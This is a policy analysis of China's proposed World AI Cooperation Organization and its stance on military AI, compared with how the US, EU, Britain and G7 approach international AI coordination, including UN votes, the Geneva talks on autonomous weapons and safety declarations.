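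The case for calling WAICO a rival to the UN is strongest where their work overlaps. The International Telecommunication Union already develops technical standards, and the Group of Friends already brings governments together on capacity-building. According to Caixin's digest, Guterres told the Shanghai conference that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined a UN network for AI capacity-building, and that the UN would soon propose a fund for AI development. China has a limited number of trainers, chips and officials to offer, so it can't assign the same ones to both WAICO and the UN unless the two share their programmes.

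WAICO's work on standards could support the UN or bypass it. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, writes in DigiChina's collection that participants in the Shanghai conference discussed what standards should govern interactions between AI agents from different countries. If WAICO's members drafted such a standard, they could take it to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, where every UN member could change it. That would help the agency work faster. Or the members could adopt the standard at once and buy only systems that meet it. By the time the agency finished its own version, dozens of countries would already have systems built to WAICO's standard, and Chinese companies would probably know that standard best.

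China also says that AI governance is too fragmented. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a state newspaper commentary on the ratification, criticises serious fragmentation and the poor representation of developing countries. WAICO may improve representation, but a new organisation with overlapping tasks makes fragmentation worse, at least at first, unless it replaces or coordinates some of the existing ones.

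China could settle much of this doubt with a formal agreement between WAICO and the UN. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, is independent but has such an agreement and reports to the General Assembly every year. If WAICO did the same, and sent its draft standards to UN bodies before adopting them, it would be reasonable to call it a supplement to the UN.

China may have had a simpler reason for going outside the UN. The United States can slow down anything at the UN that depends on consensus, but it can't do that in an organisation it hasn't joined. However, WAICO can't do much about the American companies that build many of the most capable models, so an agreement among its members on dangerous AI would mainly restrict Chinese developers. That makes WAICO poorly suited to making AI safe worldwide, but a good place for China to accept a burdensome limit if it wanted to prove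 that it was serious about safety.

### A study that tries to measure WAICO's position

Whether WAICO is a rival also depends on how much its aims differ from those of existing bodies. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the difference. They finished their draft in June 2026, a month before the signing, so they worked from China's proposal and related official texts. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and one at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro.

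They compared 15 international AI instruments and institutions, from UNESCO's ethics recommendation to the EU's AI Act. For each one they recorded who may join, on a scale from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to all. Then they judged how much it emphasises various principles, giving each principle 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of these marks into one score:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

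A positive score means that an instrument leans towards sovereignty and development, and a negative score means that it leans towards rights and safety. Finally, they gave a point for each of five pieces of formal machinery: a public charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. These are some of the results:

| Instrument or institution | Orientation | Openness to members | Formal machinery (out of 5) |
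|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| OECD AI principles | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a gap left by existing institutions. Western-led groups concentrate on rights and safety and mostly admit countries that share certain values. UN bodies are open to every country but tied to human rights. WAICO would admit any sovereign state regardless of its political values and would put development first. Guey and colleagues interpret its creation as "competitive regime creation", a political science term for dissatisfied states building a new institution to challenge the rules of existing ones.

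This conclusion from a mostly Beijing-based team is fairly blunt and closer to the objection than to the official answer, but it isn't an official admission.

The formula is the weakest part of the study, because it treats safety as the opposite of development. Chinese officials deny exactly this when they call for equal emphasis on the two and compare them to a bird's wings. A few invented documents show what the formula does with that view:

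| Invented document | Sovereignty | Development | Openness | Rights | Safety | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stresses development and safety | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stresses sovereignty and development | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Stresses everything except rights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +2 |
| Stresses all five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |

A document that gives full weight to both development and safety gets the same score as one that ignores both. Two documents can also score +2 when one gives safety full weight and the other leaves it out. So WAICO's score doesn't show that the organization gives safety little weight.

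The opposite may even be true. Guey and colleagues write that the Action Plan's principles centre on sovereignty, development and openness. If WAICO got full marks for all three, its score of +2.0 leaves one point for rights and safety together. That point could be entirely for safety, since "safety and controllability" is on the same list of principles. The disagreement between China and the West would then be mostly about rights. The score can't show whether this is the case, because the formula adds rights and safety together.

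The scale is also lopsided because it has three positive principles and two negative ones. Scores run from +3 to −2, and a document that stresses all five equally gets +1 instead of zero. The EU AI Act has the lowest possible score, −2, and WAICO has +2, one point below the highest possible.

This affects the claim that WAICO's place is empty. UNESCO's recommendation is just as open and also has a positive score, +1.0. That is half a point below China's Initiative, which Guey and colleagues put in the same corner as WAICO. Half a point is the smallest difference their scoring allows, so a different judgment about one principle could have put UNESCO's recommendation in that corner too.

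They do consider one organisation whose work might overlap with WAICO's, the International Telecommunication Union, which is open to all states and works on closing the digital divide. They argue that it is a technical agency, while WAICO would be a general organisation for governing AI. That distinction was fair in June but looks weaker now that the RCC has described WAICO's main functions as standards, compatibility and open source, which is largely technical work.

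The simplest finding, that WAICO had a purpose but almost no institutional structure, has held up best. The signing probably added at least one point, because WAICO now has a founding agreement and a list of members. The remaining points depend on the voting rules, budget and secretariat.

A better measure would score safety on its own scale, which would show whether WAICO stresses both development and safety, as Chinese officials claim, or development at safety's expense. It would still measure only what the founders wrote. What WAICO funds and which rules it adopts will be more informative, but there is no record of either yet.

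### Whom WAICO competes with

Most outside analysts see WAICO as a rival to the United States and its partners more than to the UN. In DigiChina's collection, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China calls it a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance. Schaefer considers it a deliberate counterweight to bodies like the Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly rich countries launched in 2020 around human rights and shared democratic values.

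In *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group says WAICO can be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on AI supply chains. Pax Silica can't have been the original reason for WAICO, because Washington launched it in late 2025, several months after Li proposed WAICO, but it may have given China a reason to hurry.

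Schaefer also sees WAICO as a way to steer developing countries towards Chinese AI, from the models down to the hardware. But Chinese open models are cheap and useful, so a government could have its own good reasons to join. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked in Shanghai for wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin's digest. A country that can't afford American models might reasonably prefer some dependence on China to having no advanced AI at all.

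Schaefer thinks that this makes China's offer more attractive than most, although its earlier attempts to set up organisations for governing technology haven't been very successful. Schaefer wanted to see a broader range of countries sign before believing that WAICO was gaining ground. The nine later members broaden the range slightly. Georgia and Dominica add some variety, but Iran and Sudan are unsurprising, as Belarus was. Even a long list of members would be little evidence that they pay, attend or follow the rules.

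Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, focuses on the audience for China's proposals at the conference, including WAICO. Costigan writes that Xi's language about cultural diversity, which officials in Washington are likely to dismiss, is meant for countries without leading AI companies. These countries make up most of the world and have good reason to fear missing out. Costigan expects two problems for China. Its claim to be a developing country gets harder to believe as its power grows, and the documents are unlikely to convince anyone that it would put equality and diversity above its own political preferences.

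Costigan's example is Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Taiwan is building its own language model from government data, the languages of its ethnic minorities and traditional Chinese characters, partly to rely less on Chinese models. Xi's speech defends this kind of cultural independence, but Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting it in Taiwan. WAICO could hardly help either, since China doesn't recognise Taiwan as a state and would almost certainly oppose its membership.

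Taiwan is an extreme case because China treats it as a matter of sovereignty and the UN also excludes it. A fairer test would be a dispute that China cares about less. If Indonesia asked to use WAICO's money to train a model that answered questions about Tiananmen Square accurately, the secretariat's response would show a good deal about who runs the organisation, because the project would fit the agreement's promise of fairness but Chinese censors would dislike it.

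## Human control of military AI

Unlike safety tests for chatbots, which mainly burden companies, China's promises about military AI restrict the state itself. If the government is serious about human control of weapons, its army may have to do without some weapons.

The UN's new AI bodies are not allowed to discuss military AI. Diplomats deal with autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

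### What China promises

Fu Cong told the Security Council in September 2026 that countries should take a prudent and responsible attitude to military AI, avoid misjudgements and an arms race, and ensure people always make the final decision. Xinhua reports that he also opposed using AI weapons for indiscriminate attacks or deliberate attacks on civilians.

In 2021, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority", according to SCMP's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. In its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), China called for prudence and responsibility, a balance between legitimate defence and humanitarian concerns, and safeguards that each country would choose according to its national situation. China takes a similar position on civilian AI, seeking a balance that each government decides for itself.

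China's promise about an arms race is almost impossible to test because Chinese officials haven't attached a number of weapons, a budget or a date to it. A government building autonomous weapons as fast as it can may sincerely believe it is only keeping up with its rivals. China's position on human control is easier to test because China has written down which weapons it would ban.

### Five criteria and one drone

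China proposed its definition in 2018, according to *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a post on the discussion site GreaterWrong, and repeated it in the 2022 paper. An "unacceptable" autonomous weapon has these characteristics:

1. **Lethality.** It carries enough of a payload to kill.
2. **Autonomy.** Nobody intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. **Impossibility of termination.** Once it has started, there is no way to stop it.
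4. **Indiscriminate killing.** It kills and maims whatever the conditions, the situation or the target.
5. **Evolution.** It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities further than people expected.

China suggested that countries consider a legal ban on weapons with all five characteristics. An "acceptable" weapon may be highly autonomous, as long as people can suspend it at any time and it complies with the laws of war. Those laws require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions.

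Suppose an army has a drone that carries explosives and searches an area for tanks. It chooses and attacks targets without human approval, but its operator can call it back.

| Criterion | Does the drone meet it? |
|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes |
| Autonomy | Probably not, because the operator can intervene |
| Impossibility of termination | No, because the operator can recall it |
| Indiscriminate killing | No, because it looks for tanks |
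| Evolution | No, if its software stays the same |

The drone clearly meets only one of the five criteria, so China's ban wouldn't cover it. If the army removed the recall button and programmed the drone to attack anything that moves, it would meet four criteria, but the ban still wouldn't cover it as long as the drone's software never learned anything new.

Such a drone would still be illegal, because the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons. China's proposal therefore looks even weaker, since it would ban only weapons that armies may not use anyway.

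Some weapons also fit neither of China's two categories. For example, a drone that attacks only tanks but can't be recalled isn't "unacceptable", because it is neither indiscriminate nor able to learn. It isn't "acceptable" either, because people can't suspend it. China doesn't explain what rules should apply to such a weapon. In its 2022 paper, China leaves the list of characteristics open and asks for more precise criteria for autonomy and evolution. But the ban would become even narrower if a weapon also had to meet any added criteria.

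Countries in the Geneva talks have been working with a much broader definition. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the group of government experts on these weapons (GGE on LAWS), defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The tank-hunting drone fits this definition. That wouldn't automatically make it illegal, but governments would have to decide whether to ban or regulate it.

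China has a reasonable argument against a very broad ban. A warship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, so its defences might have to fire without waiting for a person. In the 2022 paper, China warned that general prohibitions could weaken legitimate defence, and asked the experts to distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones and weapons aimed at equipment from those aimed at people. This argument supports exceptions for some weapons, but it doesn't explain why a weapon has to meet all five criteria before countries ban it.

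### What counts as the final decision

Fu's promise seems stricter than China's definition. If people must always make the final decision, an army shouldn't use a drone that decides by itself to attack. China could reply that the operator still makes the final decision, because the operator can recall the drone.

The usefulness of a recall button depends on how much time the operator has. Suppose one person supervises 50 drones, and each drone picks a target every ten minutes and attacks it five seconds later. The operator then faces a new target every 12 seconds on average and has five seconds to judge it. If the enemy jams the radio signal, the button doesn't work. China's paper specifies no minimum decision time and no maximum number of weapons per operator, and it doesn't discuss whether a weapon counts as stoppable if an enemy can block the signal.

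Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, writes in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that China's position is closer to having a person "on the loop", supervising the weapon, than to requiring someone to approve each attack. The institute is part of the US military academy at West Point, but Mako also criticises other major powers for their secrecy. China has a treaty obligation to review the legality of new weapons, but outsiders can see very little of how it does so, and the body that wants to use a weapon does most of the checking.

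### Votes at the General Assembly

China has repeatedly declined to support resolutions on autonomous weapons. In 2023 it abstained when the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved one by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The UN (2023) reported that Russia and India voted against it.

On 1 December 2025 the full Assembly voted on three resolutions about military AI. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the results.

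| Subject | For | Against | Abstained | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Abstained | Against | Against |
| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | Almost certainly for | Against | Against |
| AI in nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | 44 | Abstained | Against | Against |

Two of the entries for China are inferred. China isn't listed among the countries that opposed or abstained on the resolution on military AI in general, so it either voted for the resolution or missed the vote. China also isn't among the nine countries that opposed the resolution on nuclear command, and RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, says that every nuclear-armed state opposed that resolution or abstained, which implies that China abstained.

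In the first of the three resolutions, the Assembly asked the parties to the Geneva convention to finish the elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons "with a view to future negotiations". China abstained, although it says it supports negotiating a treaty.

In committee in November, countries voted separately on eleven paragraphs of the resolution. China abstained on all eleven, including five that nobody opposed, according to the UN's roll call. The United States opposed the resolution as a whole but voted for seven of the paragraphs and against four, while Russia opposed five and abstained on six. China seems to have decided to stay out of the whole dispute rather than object to particular sentences.

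China may simply prefer to deal with the subject in Geneva. Its *Working paper* (2025), submitted that November, called the convention "the most appropriate forum" for discussing autonomous weapons and stressed consensus. This fits awkwardly with China's reasons for making the UN the main channel. Chinese officials praise the UN because it includes every state on equal terms, but about a third of UN members haven't joined the convention, and China has a veto in talks held under it.

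Mako writes that China favours the Geneva group because the major powers take part. This is a good practical reason, since the General Assembly can't bind the armies that have the most advanced weapons, and a treaty those armies rejected would do little to restrain them. But it didn't require China to abstain in the Assembly, which was asking the Geneva group to continue its work.

China's record on the broader resolution better supports its claim about the UN, and it is also better than the United States' record. Washington had supported a similar resolution in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that Washington changed its vote because it feared a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology". However, the resolution was easy for China to accept because it set up only three days of talks.

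### Summits on responsible military AI

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on the responsible use of military AI. None of the outcomes is legally binding. The table uses RSIS's figures for the first two summits and the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) for the third.

| Summit | Outcome | Countries endorsing it | China | United States |
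|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

Waldersee (2026) reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that tensions between the United States and Europe made some countries hesitant to sign the declaration in A Coruña. Those tensions don't explain China's decision not to sign, since China had already stayed out of the Seoul document.

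China's pattern could show a real preference for the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI in general, and China didn't oppose the 2025 one, so it seems not to object to working on their proposals at the UN. But China endorsed the 2023 outcome, which also came from outside the UN, so it doesn't reject texts from outside the UN on principle.

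### Nuclear weapons

Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is short, is not a treaty, and has no means of verification. It is still unusually specific for a Chinese commitment on military AI, because it names one decision that AI must not make.

Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement does not cover the information behind that decision. Suppose an AI system misreads satellite data and reports incoming missiles, and a president with ten minutes to respond trusts the warning and orders a launch. A person made the decision, but the AI system's mistake caused it. Klare notes that many experts fear a hasty launch based on false or corrupted data.

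In its 2025 resolution on nuclear command, the Assembly went further than Xi and Biden had a year earlier, demanding human control and oversight of command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. China's abstention therefore doesn't contradict Xi's agreement with Biden, but it suggests that China won't yet accept the broader rule, even in a non-binding resolution. RSIS's explanation for the nuclear-armed states in general is that they don't want any conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. China was less hostile to the resolution than the United States, Russia, Britain and France, which all voted against it.

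### The Geneva decision of November 2026

In September 2026 all 128 parties at the Geneva talks agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

Many governments wanted to move directly to negotiating a treaty. In October, 50 states led by Ireland proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 that would end with a draft protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting.

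On 21 November the convention's review conference gave the expert group until the end of 2028 to draw up an international instrument on autonomous weapons, with work to take place in 2027 and 2028, but stopped short of a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Governments will decide only afterwards whether to make the instrument binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

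Both the United States and Russia resisted such a mandate, for somewhat different reasons:

- **The United States** preferred voluntary norms. It largely wants each country to impose its own controls in line with the laws of war.
- **Russia** argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. It also raised procedural objections and has insisted on weighing humanitarian concerns against the interests of national defence.

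The American position allows for new shared standards, as long as they are voluntary. Russia's position is harder to reconcile with any new instrument, because Russia argues that existing law has no gap to fill. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists singled out both countries for criticism.

China accepted the decision, which it could have blocked, but it wasn't one of the seven countries that led the campaign for a binding protocol (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama). The outcome is close to what China had asked for a year earlier, when it wanted the experts to continue their discussions and make "substantive progress as soon as possible" but didn't request a binding treaty.

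### Would China's ban bind China?

Critics say China supports a ban that would require it to give up nothing. Mako argues that the ban's five criteria exclude a wide range of new autonomous weapons, many of which China is developing. It is hard to imagine a commander wanting a weapon that meets all five, since it might attack the commander's own troops and nobody could stop it.

China's defenders can reply that it has at least asked for a legal instrument. It endorsed one as early as 2018, while the United States still prefers voluntary norms and Russia sees no need for new law. China also named a model, the convention's protocol on blinding laser weapons, to which it is a party. That protocol is also narrow, because it bans lasers designed to blind people permanently but lets armies use lasers for many other purposes. Governments may find it easiest to give up a weapon before anyone depends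 on it, so a ban that requires little sacrifice today could still prevent great harm later.

This reply shows that China is more open to new law than the United States or Russia, but not that it would give up a weapon it wants. Unlike the blinding laser protocol, China's five criteria don't prohibit any weapon that an army might find useful.

China's support for a treaty has always come with conditions. In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* to the convention's 2016 review conference, China called agreement on the definition and scope of autonomous weapons the "precondition and basis" for discussing anything else. In October 2025, Mako reports, it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". China can postpone a treaty indefinitely if it decides for itself when that is.

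That excuse weakened in September 2026, when the parties agreed on a definition. They still have to agree on which weapons to ban, and China can use the next two years of drafting to broaden the ban or keep it narrow. China already says that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, so it could propose banning every lethal autonomous weapon that people can't stop, whether or not the weapon learns or kills indiscriminately.

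## How the United States, Europe and Britain approach international coordination

In Geneva, Ireland led the push for a treaty on autonomous weapons and the United States resisted it. Western governments disagree about civilian AI too. On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held what New York University's Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes as its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Three Western governments gave three different answers, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026):

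- **The United States.** Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a "new global governance structure".
- **Britain.** The foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted a single set of global standards. Britain would pursue this in 2027 as president of the G20, a group of large economies.
- **France.** The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the atom and said that the international community must now regulate it.

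Barrot also urged governments to write the rules together within the UN framework and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to Xinhua reporters Shang (尚) and Tan (谭). At that meeting, France was closer to China than to the United States on where the rules should be made.

### The United States: American technology instead of common rules

Kratsios had explained the American position at the Security Council a year earlier, on 24 September 2025. He rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, he argued that broad regulation concentrates power, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He put his trust in citizens, in cooperation between statesmen and in "the independence and sovereignty of nations". He also listed "so-called existential risk" among the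 ideological fixations that he said endanger progress.

Chinese officials also appeal to sovereignty, but they argue that states, as sovereign equals, should make rules together at the UN, while Kratsios argues that states should mostly make their own. A government could use either argument to refuse foreign inspectors.

The United States offers its partners technology. Kratsios promoted an export programme for "full stack" packages, which cover everything from chips and data centres to models and applications. He said allies and trade partners could use them to build "sovereign AI ecosystems". These ecosystems would be sovereign only in a limited sense, because the American government could still restrict the next generation of chips. A country that builds its AI on Chinese chips depends on Beijing in a similar way.

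The American government used to be much friendlier to the UN. In December 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a Security Council meeting on AI, which the United Nations listed as a "signature event" of the American presidency of the Council. In his statement at the meeting, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador James Kariuki thanked the United States for its leadership in AI governance, including the first General Assembly resolution on AI. Donald Trump took office the next month, and Kratsios gave his speech nine months after Blinken's meeting. Since a treaty takes years to negotiate, governments that want one have to plan for an American position that can reverse in less than a year.

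The US position changed a little in 2026. In February the United States signed the declaration of the New Delhi AI summit, after refusing to sign the previous summit's statement in Paris, but it also voted against the UN's Scientific Panel that month. Kratsios's argument in September was milder than the year before. In the reported remarks, he no longer dismissed the worries as ideology and said only that they didn't justify a pause or a new structure. Two short speeches are weak evidence of a change of mind, though, and a dismissal would have been awkward because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just told the September meeting that AI could endanger humanity.

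The American government now coordinates with other governments outside the UN more than it did in 2025, but it chooses the partners and the subjects. It agreed to a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, and in November it brought nine other countries together in the San Francisco Declaration on supply chains.

### The European Union: binding law at home

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications. It also puts duties on developers of general-purpose models. The Act applies to any company that offers its AI in the EU, so Alibaba has to follow it there, as the French company Mistral does.

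The duties arrive in stages:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The European Commission's power to fine those developers |
| December 2027, instead of August 2026 | Rules for most high-risk uses |
| August 2028, instead of August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

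The last two dates are postponements. The Commission proposed them in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally accepted them in May 2026.

Developers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists four risks to examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. China's compulsory chatbot exam doesn't explicitly require tests for the first three.

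The EU asks about more of the dangers that worry safety researchers, but China's procedure is stricter in one respect, because it makes more companies wait before they launch. A Chinese company has to pass the country's exam and file before it launches a chatbot for the public. A company that releases a general-purpose model in Europe has to notify the Commission if the model is powerful enough, but it doesn't need approval first.

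The EU and Chinese systems also have some of the same gaps. The AI Act exempts AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it mainly regulates models that companies put on the market. Neither the European Commission nor China's regulator has clear power to approve in advance the training of a model that a company does not release.

### The European treaty on human rights

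The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and works mainly on human rights, has 46 members, including Britain and Turkey. Its convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on AI, opened for signature in September 2024. Countries that ratify it must make sure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout its life cycle.

The EU, Britain and the United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened for signature. Signing didn't bind them, because the convention takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The convention also has large gaps. It doesn't cover national defence, and it lets governments exempt their national security activities and choose how to deal with private companies.

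China has not signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and joining would be difficult. Council members and the eleven other countries that took part in the negotiations can sign it. Any other country needs an invitation, which every existing party must approve. By Chinese officials' standards, this is clearly a "small circle", or exclusive group of countries.

The convention's purpose would probably be a bigger obstacle for China than its membership rules, because a human rights treaty lets other countries ask how a government treats its own people. If a city used AI to recognise protesters' faces, for example, other parties could ask whether the people affected can find out and complain. Chinese texts mention people's rights and interests, but they also include a principle against interfering in other countries' social systems, which a government could cite to refuse to answer.

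European diplomats see human rights as compatible with working through the UN. In the 2025 debate, France called for AI governance that was "inclusive, multilateral and respectful of fundamental rights", according to the United Nations. It also warned that competing sets of rules would create new rivalries and deepen digital divides, which is consistent with China's position. That December, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security as members of the Security Council, according to *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* by the Stimson Center, an American think tank. European governments discuss AI at the UN and support its new bodies, but they have made their binding commitments elsewhere.

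### Britain: from Bletchley to Manchester

Britain organised the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China, despite objections from some British politicians. China signed the resulting declaration, along with the United States, the EU and 26 other countries. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether by accident or on purpose, but the declaration imposes no duties on them.

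On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed that governments should help test new models before release. So from the start, Britain had a wide group for stating shared concerns and a smaller one for testing models.

The narrower group grew into a network of government institutes that test AI. Its founding members in 2024 were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They compare testing methods and run joint exercises. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

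Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to signal a focus on crime and national security. The change would be almost invisible in Chinese, since *anquan* can translate both "safety" and "security".

The International AI Safety Report, another result of Bletchley, reviews research on AI's risks with the participation of Chinese experts. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the advisory panel for the first full edition. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel. Britain's David Lammy told the Security Council in 2025 that the report's secretariat was in Britain, so the British government supports a scientific exercise much like the UN's.

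On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20. He warned that AI was approaching a point at which it could improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the core principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". This is nearly what Xi had said in Shanghai in July. Burnham wants urgent agreement on four guardrails:

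1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Chinese officials have publicly supported most of the first and fourth. TC260's guidance overlaps with some of the second. The third would be new for China, because it has not proposed at the UN that outsiders check its companies.

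Britain does not yet have a law that requires independent checks. Burnham "asked" AI companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with independent evaluation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. One practical reason for this order is that most of the companies that build the leading models are American or Chinese. But a British law would show other governments how independent checks could work and make it harder for companies to dismiss the third guardrail as a wish.

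The G20's great advantage for Burnham is that both the United States and China belong to it. Krasodomski (2026) of Chatham House, a London think tank, argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs both countries' support. This is surely right, and both would have to make concessions, with Washington accepting at least some common rules and Beijing accepting some independent scrutiny.

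In September, Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker" between the United States and China, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. In November, Britain signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry responded by warning against small circles. Britain could still act as a broker, but signing gave Chinese officials an obvious reason to doubt its neutrality.

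### The G7's code for developers

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began its own work on AI in 2023 under Japan's presidency. This work, called the Hiroshima process, produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that October. The code asks developers to look for dangers such as models that help with weapons, enable cyberattacks or copy themselves.

Under the G7 code, organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that undermine democratic values or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. Three months earlier, at the UN Security Council, China's ambassador had asked leading companies for similar restraint. Neither the G7 nor China explained who would decide whether a technology was too risky.

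Companies that follow the G7's code can fill in a questionnaire about what they do, and the OECD has published their answers since 2025. This makes it easier to compare companies, but nobody has to verify the answers. Around fifty other countries have joined a "Friends Group" that supports the process and can endorse the code, though they didn't write it. China isn't one of them, and the phrase "democratic values" makes it unlikely to join.

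### Who signed what

The summits that began at Bletchley have continued, and in November 2026 France added the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Neither the summit texts nor the Paris Call is legally binding.

| Text | China | United States | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
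| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The statement from the 2025 Paris summit was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable. About sixty countries and organisations, including China, signed it. Britain refused because it wanted more practical detail on global governance and more on national security. The United States refused for nearly the opposite reason. Its vice-president, JD Vance, used the summit to warn against excessive regulation.

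Almost ninety countries and organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It focused on spreading the benefits of AI and kept its commitments voluntary, which helped it win support from both the United States and China. A declaration can still gain broad support while being explicit about danger. At Bletchley, both countries accepted a warning about catastrophe, as long as it came with no obligations.

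### The Paris Call

The Paris Call goes into more detail than the summit declarations. In the full text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments and companies promise to build a common framework for testing advanced models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The signatories will publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, and policymakers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

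Developers also promise to have ways to shut down models "within their control", even during training and internal use, two stages that China's exam doesn't cover. That wording excludes copies of open models that other people run. Like TC260, the signatories recognize the danger of people stripping the safeguards from open models, and they say they want to address it without losing the benefits of openness.

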